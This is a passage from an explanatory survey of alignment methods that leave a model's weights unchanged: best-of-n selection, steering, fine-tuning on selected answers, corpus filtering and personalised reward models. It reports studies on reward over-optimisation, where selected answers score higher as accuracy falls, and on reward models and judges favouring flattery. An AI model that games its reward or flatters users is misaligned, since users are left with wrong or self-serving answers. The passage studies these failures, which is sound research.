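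The researchers applied the method to models that had only been pre-trained. Qwen3-8B-Base rose from 8.8 to 44.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 69.0% to 79.2% on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Weaker models gained less. Mistral-7B, for example, rose from 2.2 to 7.2 on AlpacaEval 2. A small reward model worked nearly as well as a large one on MATH-500. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the score was 72.0% with a reward model of 0.6 billion parameters and 72.2% with one of 8 billion.

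Across five models and both kinds of task, the method took between 8 and 35 times as long as ordinary generation, though the researchers didn't use software that speeds up generation in batches. On open-ended tasks, for example, Qwen3-8B-Base took 415 seconds per question instead of 21.

Some of the improvement comes from getting a pre-trained model to answer at all. In one test on MATH-500, the share of Llama 3 8B's outputs with a final answer in the required format rose from 3.2% to 28.5%, while accuracy rose only from 1.6% to 4.2%. The main results also lack a comparison with best-of-n. In the tuning tests, accuracy was highest with a starting pool of 25 answers, the largest that Wang and colleagues tried, which suggests that simply picking the highest-scoring answer could account for part of the gain.

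### Methods that change the policy's internal state or insert tokens

Kanai, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) steer a policy without training it by adding random noise to its internal state just before the output layer. They score the resulting answers and shift the next round of noise towards whatever produced high scores. The method reaches higher rewards than best-of-n for the same number of samples.

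Lin and Zhang use the reward model's gradient to estimate how changing a token would affect the score. When the policy's next-token prediction is very uncertain, their method inserts a token that should raise the score according to the gradient, then lets the policy continue. On MMLU-Pro, the method reached 54.0% accuracy, compared with 52.5% for best-of-64, and took less than a third of the time. On short chat answers, it was slower than best-of-64 and only slightly better.

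### Selection with a limit on harm

A single score can hide a trade-off between helpfulness and safety. Chittepu and colleagues therefore use a reward model for helpfulness (r) and a separate cost model for harmfulness (c). They select answers by r − λc, where λ sets how much helpfulness to give up to avoid a unit of harm. Raising λ reduces the average harm, so a quick search over a small set of prompts can find the lowest λ that keeps the average within a chosen limit. For one Llama model, that λ was 0.6.

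With this combined score, best-of-n performed better than the other methods that don't change the policy's weights. It was more helpful than a version of DPO adapted for safety, and about as harmless. Safe-RLHF, which trains the policy by reinforcement learning under the same kind of limit, gave the best overall balance of helpfulness and harmlessness.

The ranking was similar when GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, but under this judge, changing λ made almost no difference to best-of-n's ratings. Chittepu and colleagues point out that GPT-4o-mini tended to rate an answer similarly for helpfulness and harmlessness (a correlation of 0.73), while the main evaluation models' ratings were much less correlated (0.13). They may be right that GPT-4o-mini was the worse judge, but the main evaluation models came from the same research group as the preference data, so they could share some errors with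 the models that selected the answers.

### Fine-tuning on high-scoring answers

All the methods so far need extra computation every time someone asks a question. A developer can instead do the extra computation once, by fine-tuning the policy on its own best answers. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and describes it as the simplest way to use a reward model. The policy typically generates 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the policy on the best ones with the same loss as in supervised fine-tuning. The developers of Llama 2's chat model used this method.

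If a policy learned to imitate its best-of-16 answers perfectly, one sample from the new policy would be as good as the best of 16 from the old one. After a second round, one sample would match the best of 256, although the two rounds would have taken only 32 samples per prompt. The bound on the KL divergence would rise from 1.8 to 4.5. Repeated selection can therefore optimise as strongly as reinforcement learning, and it needs similar limits.

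In *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023), a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote a batch of answers in each step and trained on the highest-scoring one, with a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The loop of writing, scoring and updating is the same as in RLHF, but the update is ordinary supervised training. Without the penalty, the model reached the highest rewards but gave very similar answers to different prompts. Adding the penalty lowered the rewards slightly and kept the answers almost as varied as the original model's.

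In 100 runs with different settings, the reward rose in 85% of the SuperHF runs and 15% of the PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs broke down completely. When both methods started from an instruction-tuned model and used their best settings, SuperHF reached higher rewards than PPO. The SuperHF model's probabilities on a multiple-choice test also matched its accuracy more closely than the PPO model's did. However, SuperHF took about six times as long to train.

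The researchers spent months tuning PPO. Reinforcement learning is better developed in 2026, so their comparison is weak evidence about how it performs now. Their judge, GPT-4, also had circular preferences. It preferred SuperHF to Alpaca, a model trained to imitate an OpenAI model. It preferred Alpaca to a model trained simply on the answers raters had chosen, but it preferred that model to SuperHF.

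### One threshold for many prompts

Picking the best answer to each prompt only compares scores for the same prompt, which are comparable. Picking the best answers overall, or every answer above a threshold, also compares scores across prompts, but the Bradley-Terry fit doesn't put scores for different prompts on a common scale.

Lambert illustrates the two kinds of selection with five prompts and four answers to each. Selecting per prompt keeps the top answer to each one. Selecting the top five overall keeps two answers to the third prompt, scored 0.9 and 0.7, and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored 0.6. He warns that selecting overall can favour easy prompts.

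The undetermined constant for each prompt makes this problem worse. If we add 0.6 to all four scores for the fifth prompt, the reward model fits the raters' comparisons exactly as well as before. But the top five now includes all four of that prompt's answers, even the worst, and no answers from three of the other prompts.

The limit on harm in the previous experiment has a similar weakness. When comparing answers to the same prompt, the constants cancel, so r − λc ranks the answers properly. But the limit applies to the average cost over many prompts. If the cost model learned only from comparisons, as the description of its training suggests, those comparisons don't determine how much harm a given average represents.

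One remedy is to standardise the scores within each prompt, as Energy-Based Decoding does. This removes any information about whether a prompt's answers are all good or all bad, so a developer who wants to discard prompts with only bad answers needs another kind of score, such as one learned from ratings or from labels marking answers as correct or incorrect.

The best-known filter of this kind works on images. LAION, a non-profit group that published more than five billion captioned images, trained a small network to predict how people would rate an image's appearance from 1 to 10. The developers of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, used only images with a predicted rating above 5 in later stages of its training. A single threshold makes sense there because the raters all used the same scale. However, many of the ratings came from a photography-contest website, so its members' taste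 influenced what the generator learned to draw.

### Filtering and labelling a corpus

Filtering discards everything a model could have learned from low-scoring text. Score-conditioned training instead keeps the text and labels it with its score. Mukobi and colleagues describe an early example, Quark, which sorts a model's answers into bands by reward and gives each band its own marker. The model trains on all the answers, each with its marker in front, so it learns to write bad answers only after the markers for lower bands. A KL penalty keeps it close to the original model. When someone uses the model, the system supplies the top band's marker before the model writes its answer.

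Korbak, Shi and colleagues applied the idea to pre-training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They tried to reduce toxic language, personal information and badly formatted program code, using a separate automatic scorer for each. Only the toxicity scorer had learned from people's judgements, so the study tests rules as well as preferences. They scored the training text sentence by sentence, or line by line for code, and compared ordinary pre-training with five methods that used the scores.

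Putting a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment gave the best trade-off between avoiding unwanted text and keeping the model's abilities. It reduced unwanted text by up to a factor of ten. It also worked better than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning with the same feedback, which suggests that it is easier to train good habits from the start than to replace bad ones. However, the models had only 124 million parameters, and toxicity is much easier to score than tact or good judgement.

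A filter's mistakes are hard to notice because nobody sees the discarded text. For example, some reward models score words for minority groups very low. A developer who filtered a corpus with one of these models could remove harmless text about those groups along with abusive text.

### Comparison with RLHF

The methods differ most in when the developer pays for them and in what access they need.

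| Method | Extra computing | Access needed | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n answers instead of one, for every request | The policy's answers | Stop selecting |
| Token-level steering | Reward scores throughout every answer | The policy's token probabilities | Stop steering |
| Fine-tuning on selected answers | Sampling and training, once or in rounds | The policy's weights | Restore the old weights |
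| Filtering or labelling a corpus | Scoring the corpus once | Control of training from an early stage | Train again |
| RLHF | Repeated sampling, scoring and training | The policy's weights | Restore the old weights |

Best-of-n works even with a model that a developer can use only through an API, as long as the model gives varied answers. It is also the easiest method to adjust, since a new reward model takes effect with the next request, which is useful when users want different things.

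When a model is heavily used, training it takes less compute than best-of-n sampling. If a developer samples 16 answers to each of 100,000 prompts and fine-tunes the policy on the best ones, the sampling takes 1.6 million answers. Serving users with best-of-16 takes 15 extra answers per request, so the extra answers exceed 1.6 million after about 107,000 requests. A popular chatbot would reach that number quickly.

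Best-of-n is competitive with RLHF on quality for moderate amounts of optimisation, but it can only return something the policy has already written. If a policy solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-16 will almost never find a solution. Reinforcement learning can make a rare success more common and then improve on it. In the experiment with a limit on harm, the policy trained by reinforcement learning did best under both kinds of judge.

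### Which dangers remain

Best-of-n reduces one danger of a flawed score. It can return an answer only if that answer is among the n samples, so it can't make any answer more than n times as common. If the policy writes a strange answer once in a million times, best-of-16 will return it at most 16 times in a million, however high it scores. Under the KL-regularised optimum, a modest scoring error could make the same answer dominate the output.

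Selection offers no such protection against faults that are already common. If one answer in ten flatters the user and the reward model always scores flattery highest, best-of-16 returns a flattering answer 81% of the time.

Over-optimisation also appears as n grows. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model answer school mathematics problems and used a general-purpose reward model to choose among its answers. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Lin and Zhang saw the same pattern on MMLU-Pro with a much stronger reward model. The selected answers' scores kept rising after their accuracy began to fall.

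### Regularised selection

The simplest protection is to keep n modest. Another is to choose among the samples at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), instead of taking the top scorer. In the three-answer example with β = 1, the chance of returning the top answer settles at 53% as n grows, while under best-of-n it approaches 100%. Extra samples bring the result closer to the KL-regularised optimum but do not push it past that point.

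A related method by Huang and colleagues uses rejection sampling to keep the selected answers close to the policy's usual ones. It has strong theoretical guarantees, including one about how performance changes as n grows. Yu and colleagues object that it is too conservative in practice because it penalises all unusual answers equally, including unusually good ones.

A method called caution lowers each answer's score according to how unfamiliar the answer looks. It uses a small network trained to reproduce the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers from the policy. The network predicts that state less accurately for strange answers, so a large error indicates that the reward model may be unreliable. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from each score, then picks the answer with the highest result. This takes about as much computation as scoring the answers a second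 time.

On the school mathematics problems, caution raised the peak accuracy from 79.3% to 82.6%, and accuracy was still 81.1% with 512 samples. It helped less on the difficult reasoning tasks, where accuracy still fell from 18.5% to 11.0%. The network had trained only on answers to school mathematics problems.

The researchers also tried ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer. That gave 80.3% on school mathematics with 512 samples, almost as good as the full method, and 22.1% on the reasoning tasks, twice the full method's result. Much of the improvement therefore came from avoiding odd answers, and on the harder tasks, using this reward model's score made the results worse.

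Caution is unlikely to fix a fault that is common in the policy's ordinary answers. If the policy often flatters users, the network will register flattering answers as typical, and the method will subtract little from their scores.

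## Adapting reward models to groups and individual users

When a system chooses among answers by score, changing the score can change what the user sees, even if the policy's weights stay the same. In the earlier example of three notes about loud music, 60% of raters like the joke best and 40% like the plain note best, but a pooled reward model ranks the plain note first for everyone. With a separate score for each user, the system could sample the same notes and give each person their favourite.

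*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) describes a question that splits people 51 to 49. A system that always gives the majority's answer disappoints 49% of users every time. A system that gives each answer in proportion to its support disappoints everyone about half the time. A system that knows what each user prefers can avoid both problems.

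A personal score can replace the pooled one in any method that leaves the policy unchanged. Best-of-n then returns the answer with the highest personal score, and token-level steering uses the personal score in place of r in the decoding rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out that developers can also train a policy on personal scores. However, training a separate policy for each of a million users would take a great deal of compute.

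Like any selection method, choosing responses with a user's reward model works only if the policy already writes some that the user wants. Even a perfect model of someone's sense of humour is of little use if the policy rarely jokes.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

The simplest design scores each quality, such as helpfulness or brevity, separately and adds the scores using weights that the user or developer chooses. Suppose a tenant asks whether a landlord may enter without notice. One answer explains the law and its exceptions, and the other takes two sentences. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 4 for each quality.

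| | Helpfulness | Brevity | Total with weights 0.9 and 0.1 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 4 | 1 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Short answer | 3 | 4 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

The long answer ranks higher when helpfulness has more than 75% of the weight. Changing the ranking requires no retraining and no data from the user except the weights.

The expensive part is the earlier step of collecting ratings of each quality. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* that detailed human ratings cost a lot and that labels from GPT models can introduce biases.

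Weights can also be misleading if the scores have different scales. Suppose the developer uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit each score to comparisons. If raters agree 98% of the time on which of two answers is shorter, the gap in brevity scores is log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9. If they agree 70% of the time on which is more helpful, the gap in helpfulness scores is 0.85. With equal weights, the brevity gap would almost always outweigh the helpfulness gap. Scores fitted to ratings on a common scale are less likely to have this problem.

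A weighted sum can't represent some preferences. If a third answer scored 2.4 on both qualities, no choice of weights would put it first, because one of the other two always totals at least 2.5. So a user who wants this balanced answer can't get it by adjusting the weights.

### A few coefficients for each user

People can't always say what they want, so other designs infer the weights from a user's choices. Luo and colleagues start from an existing reward model, whose final layer multiplies each number in the internal state by a weight. For each of about 550,000 preference pairs, they subtract the internal state for the rejected answer from that for the chosen one. They apply principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions along which data vary most, to these differences. Each direction can serve as a final layer that gives its own score, and they keep the top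 100 directions.

A new user supplies a few comparisons, and score i is weighted in proportion to exp(−Lᵢ), where Lᵢ is its average Bradley-Terry loss on those comparisons. The loss on each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability that the score assigned to the user's choice, so the weight is proportional to the geometric mean of these probabilities. A score with a mean of 80% gets twice the weight of one with a mean of 40%.

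With five comparisons per "user", the method raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.4% to 90.0%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 84.4% to 93.1%. However, each "user" was a category in a test set, such as humour or scientific rigour, and not a person. There were five such categories. For the smaller model, 100 random directions weighted in the same way reached 84.8%, so most of the gain came from having many scores to choose from, and less from the principal components.

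Barreto and colleagues train a network to learn a set of features that all raters share, together with coefficients for how much each rater likes or dislikes each feature. Their training data use an anonymous label to record which rater made each choice. For a new user, the features stay fixed and only the coefficients need fitting. This is logistic regression, which is simple enough for a small computer.

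The method was tested on simulated users who liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. That allows 8,192 different combinations of preferences. After ten comparisons from a new user, a model with 32 learned features predicted about 70% of that user's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

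Refitting only the final layer of an ordinary pooled reward model gave no improvement. Barreto and colleagues conclude that a network trained without distinguishing raters doesn't learn the features on which raters differ. Luo and colleagues did get gains from pooled networks, perhaps because training on pooled ratings still teaches a network to represent broad qualities like humour, but does little to teach it narrow ones like the number of adverbs.

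The researchers also used these scores for personalised best-of-n. Two Gemma models wrote 40 answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the adapted score to pick one answer and the pooled score to pick another. The simulated users preferred the answer picked with the adapted score more often, by a margin that grew with the number of answers available.

### Scores conditioned on past choices

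*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents VPL, a method that requires no fitting for a new user. An encoder network turns a handful of the user's past comparisons into a short list of numbers, z, that represents the user's tastes. The reward model, a second network, takes z as an input along with the prompt and answer.

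The networks are trained together on data with several comparisons per person. The training objective favours accurate predictions of a person's other choices from z, and penalises the encoder for moving z far from a standard distribution. The encoder gives a range of plausible values for z, so the system can estimate its uncertainty about a user and choose questions to reduce it. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed.

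In the main language test, one simulated user preferred the more helpful answer and another the more honest one. With two to eight comparisons from the user, VPL raised the accuracy of a reward model based on Llama 2 7B from 47.2% to 76.4%. With four simulated users and the much smaller GPT-2, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 61.5%. The researchers removed the comparisons on which all users agreed, so the pooled model could hardly have beaten chance in the two-user test. These results show that VPL can tell users apart, but it would help less on ordinary prompts.

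Comparisons don't determine how one user's scores should be scaled relative to another's. When Poddar and colleagues used VPL's scores to train a single policy for many users, some users' scores were far larger than others', which interfered with learning. They replaced each score with the average probability that the user would prefer that outcome to others in the data, so every user's scores were between 0 and 1.

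### Written principles

A generative reward model can take a user's or organisation's principles as part of its instructions. A housing charity might write that answers should state the tenant's rights before suggesting a solicitor, and should never advise withholding rent. The model is given these principles with the prompt and the answers, then picks the answer that fits the principles better. The charity doesn't need to supply any comparisons, and its staff can read and correct the principles.

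Written descriptions and principles help only if the judge applies them properly. Describing a group in the prompt barely changed the scores of the classic reward models that Elle tested, and a Gemma judge given Anthropic's constitution still favoured flattery.

Users may also need help working out their principles. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, a language model led each user through a conversation in which the user criticised examples of an agent's behaviour. A second model then scored new behaviour using the conversation as context. In studies with 30 participants, the second model was 9–12% more accurate than a similar scorer without the conversation.

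A list of what a user wants helps a reward model more than a record of what they have written. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, gave reward models users' past questions and stories, and accuracy fell. They then trained a separate model to turn this history into criteria for the current question. With those criteria, the reward models regained the lost accuracy and were often more accurate than they had been without any user information. The model that wrote the criteria had learned from users' actual criteria, which a new service wouldn't have at first.

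### Accuracy on simulated users and real people

The largest gains from personalisation come from simulated users. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they carry over to real people. Its reward model has one set of weights shared by all users and a set of adjustments for each user. Setting the adjustments to zero gives a pooled score, and comparing it with the personalised one isolates what personalisation adds.

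| Study | Users | Comparisons per user | Pooled | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 2B | Five test categories | 5 | 71.4% | 90.0% |
| Poddar and colleagues, 7B | Two simulated users | 2–8 | 47.2% | 76.4% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, 8B | 60 simulated users | 240 before splitting | 52.2% | 91.1% |
| Eldagla and colleagues, 8B | 200 real people | Median of 225 | 67% | 67% |

The data on real people came from Community Alignment, a data set with participants in five countries. Personal adjustments changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. They didn't help even for people with more than 200 comparisons. For people outside the training set, adjustments based on five comparisons made predictions 1.2 points worse, because they fitted noise. There was also no reliable gain on PRISM, which has far fewer comparisons per person.

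Fitting the pooled score's shared weights to Community Alignment did raise accuracy by three points over the original reward model, including for people who weren't in the training data. A developer with data from a particular population may therefore gain more by fitting one score to that population than by fitting a separate score to each member.

Eldagla and colleagues also trace some earlier success to a formatting bug. *LoRe* (2025) introduced a similar design, with a shared set of scores and a few weights per user. Its public code formatted rejected answers as lists in code, with brackets and quotation marks, while chosen answers were plain text, so the model could use the brackets to tell them apart. Fixing the bug cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model. The *LoRe* team confirmed in correspondence that the bug had affected their published figures.

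This is the best evidence against large gains from personalisation, but it doesn't show that people's tastes are alike. Eldagla and colleagues computed their scores from the internal state of a pooled Skywork reward model, and Barreto and colleagues had found that such a network can lack the features on which users differ. The tests on simulated users don't rule this out, because the researchers built those users' tastes from directions in the same internal state. A network trained from the start to distinguish real people might do better.

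Some studies with real users don't have *LoRe*'s problem. *P-GenRM* (2026), for example, reports tests on choices by Chatbot Arena users. Llama 3.1 8B was 58.5% accurate with a user's past choices added to the prompt, and 62.2% accurate when asked to infer a persona and scoring criteria. A reward model with ordinary fine-tuning on preferences reached 67.2%, again beating the personalised prompts.

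### The benchmarks in use in 2026

Many tests of personalised reward models still rely on invented users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) lists three widely used benchmarks. Two are versions of the helpfulness-and-honesty test from the VPL study, one with two users and one with four. In the third, PersonalLLM, each user is a different mixture of existing reward models. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) instead uses real people's choices from PRISM and OpenAI's summary data. For the summaries, it uses 100 or 150 comparisons from each person in the training set and 50 from each new person, which is a lot to ask of someone with a simple preference, such as for shorter answers.

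*Personalized RewardBench* has 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with criteria for what that person wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer to meet the criteria and another to avoid them. The best reward model, also Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly on 72% to 76% of questions, depending on the topic. VPL scored between 58% and 67%, which was higher than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model trained on the same data in two of the three topics, but lower than several general-purpose reward models.

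That comparison put personalised methods at a disadvantage because the models didn't see the user's history by default, and each person had only one question, which left no past choices to learn from. The general-purpose models scored above chance without knowing anything about the user, which Ma and colleagues attribute to overlap between personal criteria and what most people want. Human raters also scored the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points out of 5 lower for general helpfulness, so some of the models' success may come from recognising the more helpful answer.

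Ma and colleagues say their benchmark predicts how well a reward model will work in practice. In a test of just six reward models, it predicted performance better than two earlier benchmarks, but its rank correlation with performance was only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests reward models by having them choose among 64 candidate texts for users of Amazon, Yelp and Google, and measures how closely the chosen text overlaps with a reference. A scorer that used only a profile of the user's content did as well as VPL, which needed labelled comparisons from each user. A language model prompted with a description of the user did little better than choosing at random.

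People's own judgements are harder to predict. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained several small reward models to predict human ratings of personalised answers, but their predictions had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the actual ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about as well. Even trained raters agreed only moderately with each other, probably because they were judging what would suit somebody else.

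### The Habermas Machine

Sometimes a group needs one answer that all its members can accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built at Google DeepMind for this purpose. It predicts each person's preferences separately and then combines the predictions by an explicit vote.

About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A fine-tuned language model then drafts many possible group statements. A personalised reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft. The system ranks the drafts for each person based on these predictions, then uses the rankings as votes in a simulated election.

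The participants rank the leading drafts themselves. They then write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to draft and select revised statements. After a second vote, the participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* names the Schulze method as the kind of voting rule used. This method compares every pair of statements by how many people prefer each. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the results form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest victory. Adding a near-copy of a statement doesn't split its vote.

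The rule can change the outcome. Suppose three of five people rank the notes A, B, C and the other two rank them B, C, A, where A is the joke and B is the plain note. The joke beats each of the other notes by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method. A Bradley-Terry fit to the same choices would put the plain note first. Neither result is obviously right. With separate predictions, the group can see that two members rank the joke last, and can choose a different rule without retraining. With a pooled score, training fixes how the preferences are combined, and nobody can recover the individual rankings from the score.

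The group could instead average how strongly each member would agree with a statement, or choose the statement that its least satisfied member likes best. The essay points out that averaging assumes the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and that it rewards people who exaggerate. Rankings remove that incentive but discard real differences in how strongly people feel.

Tessler and colleagues ran experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK. In one, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a participant who had received some training as a mediator and could earn a bonus. People preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer on average, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. No professional mediators took part, so the experiment provides little evidence about how the system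 compares with them.

In the main experiments, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of the question grew by about eight percentage points, and in one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't increase when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

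The system's statements reflected minority as well as majority opinions. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average, and in an analysis of the text their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population and again found that agreement increased.

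According to the essay, tests that removed parts of the system showed that the simulated election contributed most to people's endorsement of the statements. Those tests support predicting each person's preferences and using the predictions to select a statement, but they don't show that the Schulze method works better than other voting rules. A fair voting rule also can't correct biased predictions. If the reward model predicts the preferences of fluent writers more accurately than those of people who write in non-standard English, the election will misrepresent the second group. The essay suggests showing participants their predicted rankings so they can correct them.

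### Objections and shared limits

Personal scores could reinforce what users already believe. If someone consistently chooses answers that support one political party, a score fitted to those choices will be higher for such answers, and the user may rarely see a good argument for the other side. People also choose their newspapers, but they know which paper they bought, whereas someone asking a factual question may not realise that a learned score affected the answer. Developers can reduce the risk by using personal scores for tone, length and format, and a shared score for factual accuracy.

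Flattery is a harder problem because the user's choices can be sincere. If a user picks the more agreeable of two answers 80% of the time, a Bradley-Terry fit gives agreement an advantage of log(0.8/0.2), or 1.4 points. A flattering answer would then outscore a correct one that would otherwise lead by one point. A pooled score would also include the choices of people who prefer candour. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings in 2025 still arose from pooled feedback, and personal scores could fit each user's weakness for flattery more closely. Written principles offer some protection, since a person who enjoys flattery may still write "tell me when I'm wrong".

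Preference data can also reveal much about someone's politics, health or religion. With Barreto and colleagues' design, a user's coefficients can be fitted on the user's device, so the comparisons needn't leave it. But the coefficients may still be revealing, and the company needs them if the system selects answers on its servers. VPL's encoder grouped simulated users by what they valued, which is as useful for profiling as for prediction. A page of principles can be just as sensitive, but the user can read it and delete parts of it.

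Finally, some users want harmful things. Luo and colleagues warn that their method doesn't control what each score means, so some scores could capture harmful preferences. The people affected may also have no say in the ratings, as when someone who likes threatening notes teaches the system to write them and sends them to neighbours.

The usual reply is to personalise only within limits that apply to everyone. Barreto and colleagues note that their design makes it easy to add a safety feature alongside the learned ones. However, if safety is an ordinary term in a weighted sum, other terms can outweigh it. An answer that loses three points for containing a threat still gains a point overall if the user's personal score adds four. It is safer to first discard answers that break a shared limit, then rank the rest by personal score. Such a limit needs a score that is comparable across prompts,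 such as one trained on labels that mark answers as harmful or acceptable.

Someone still has to set the limits, and users will disagree about them just as raters disagree about answers. A developer may allow insults in a comedy sketch and forbid them in a letter to a neighbour, and some users will object to each decision.
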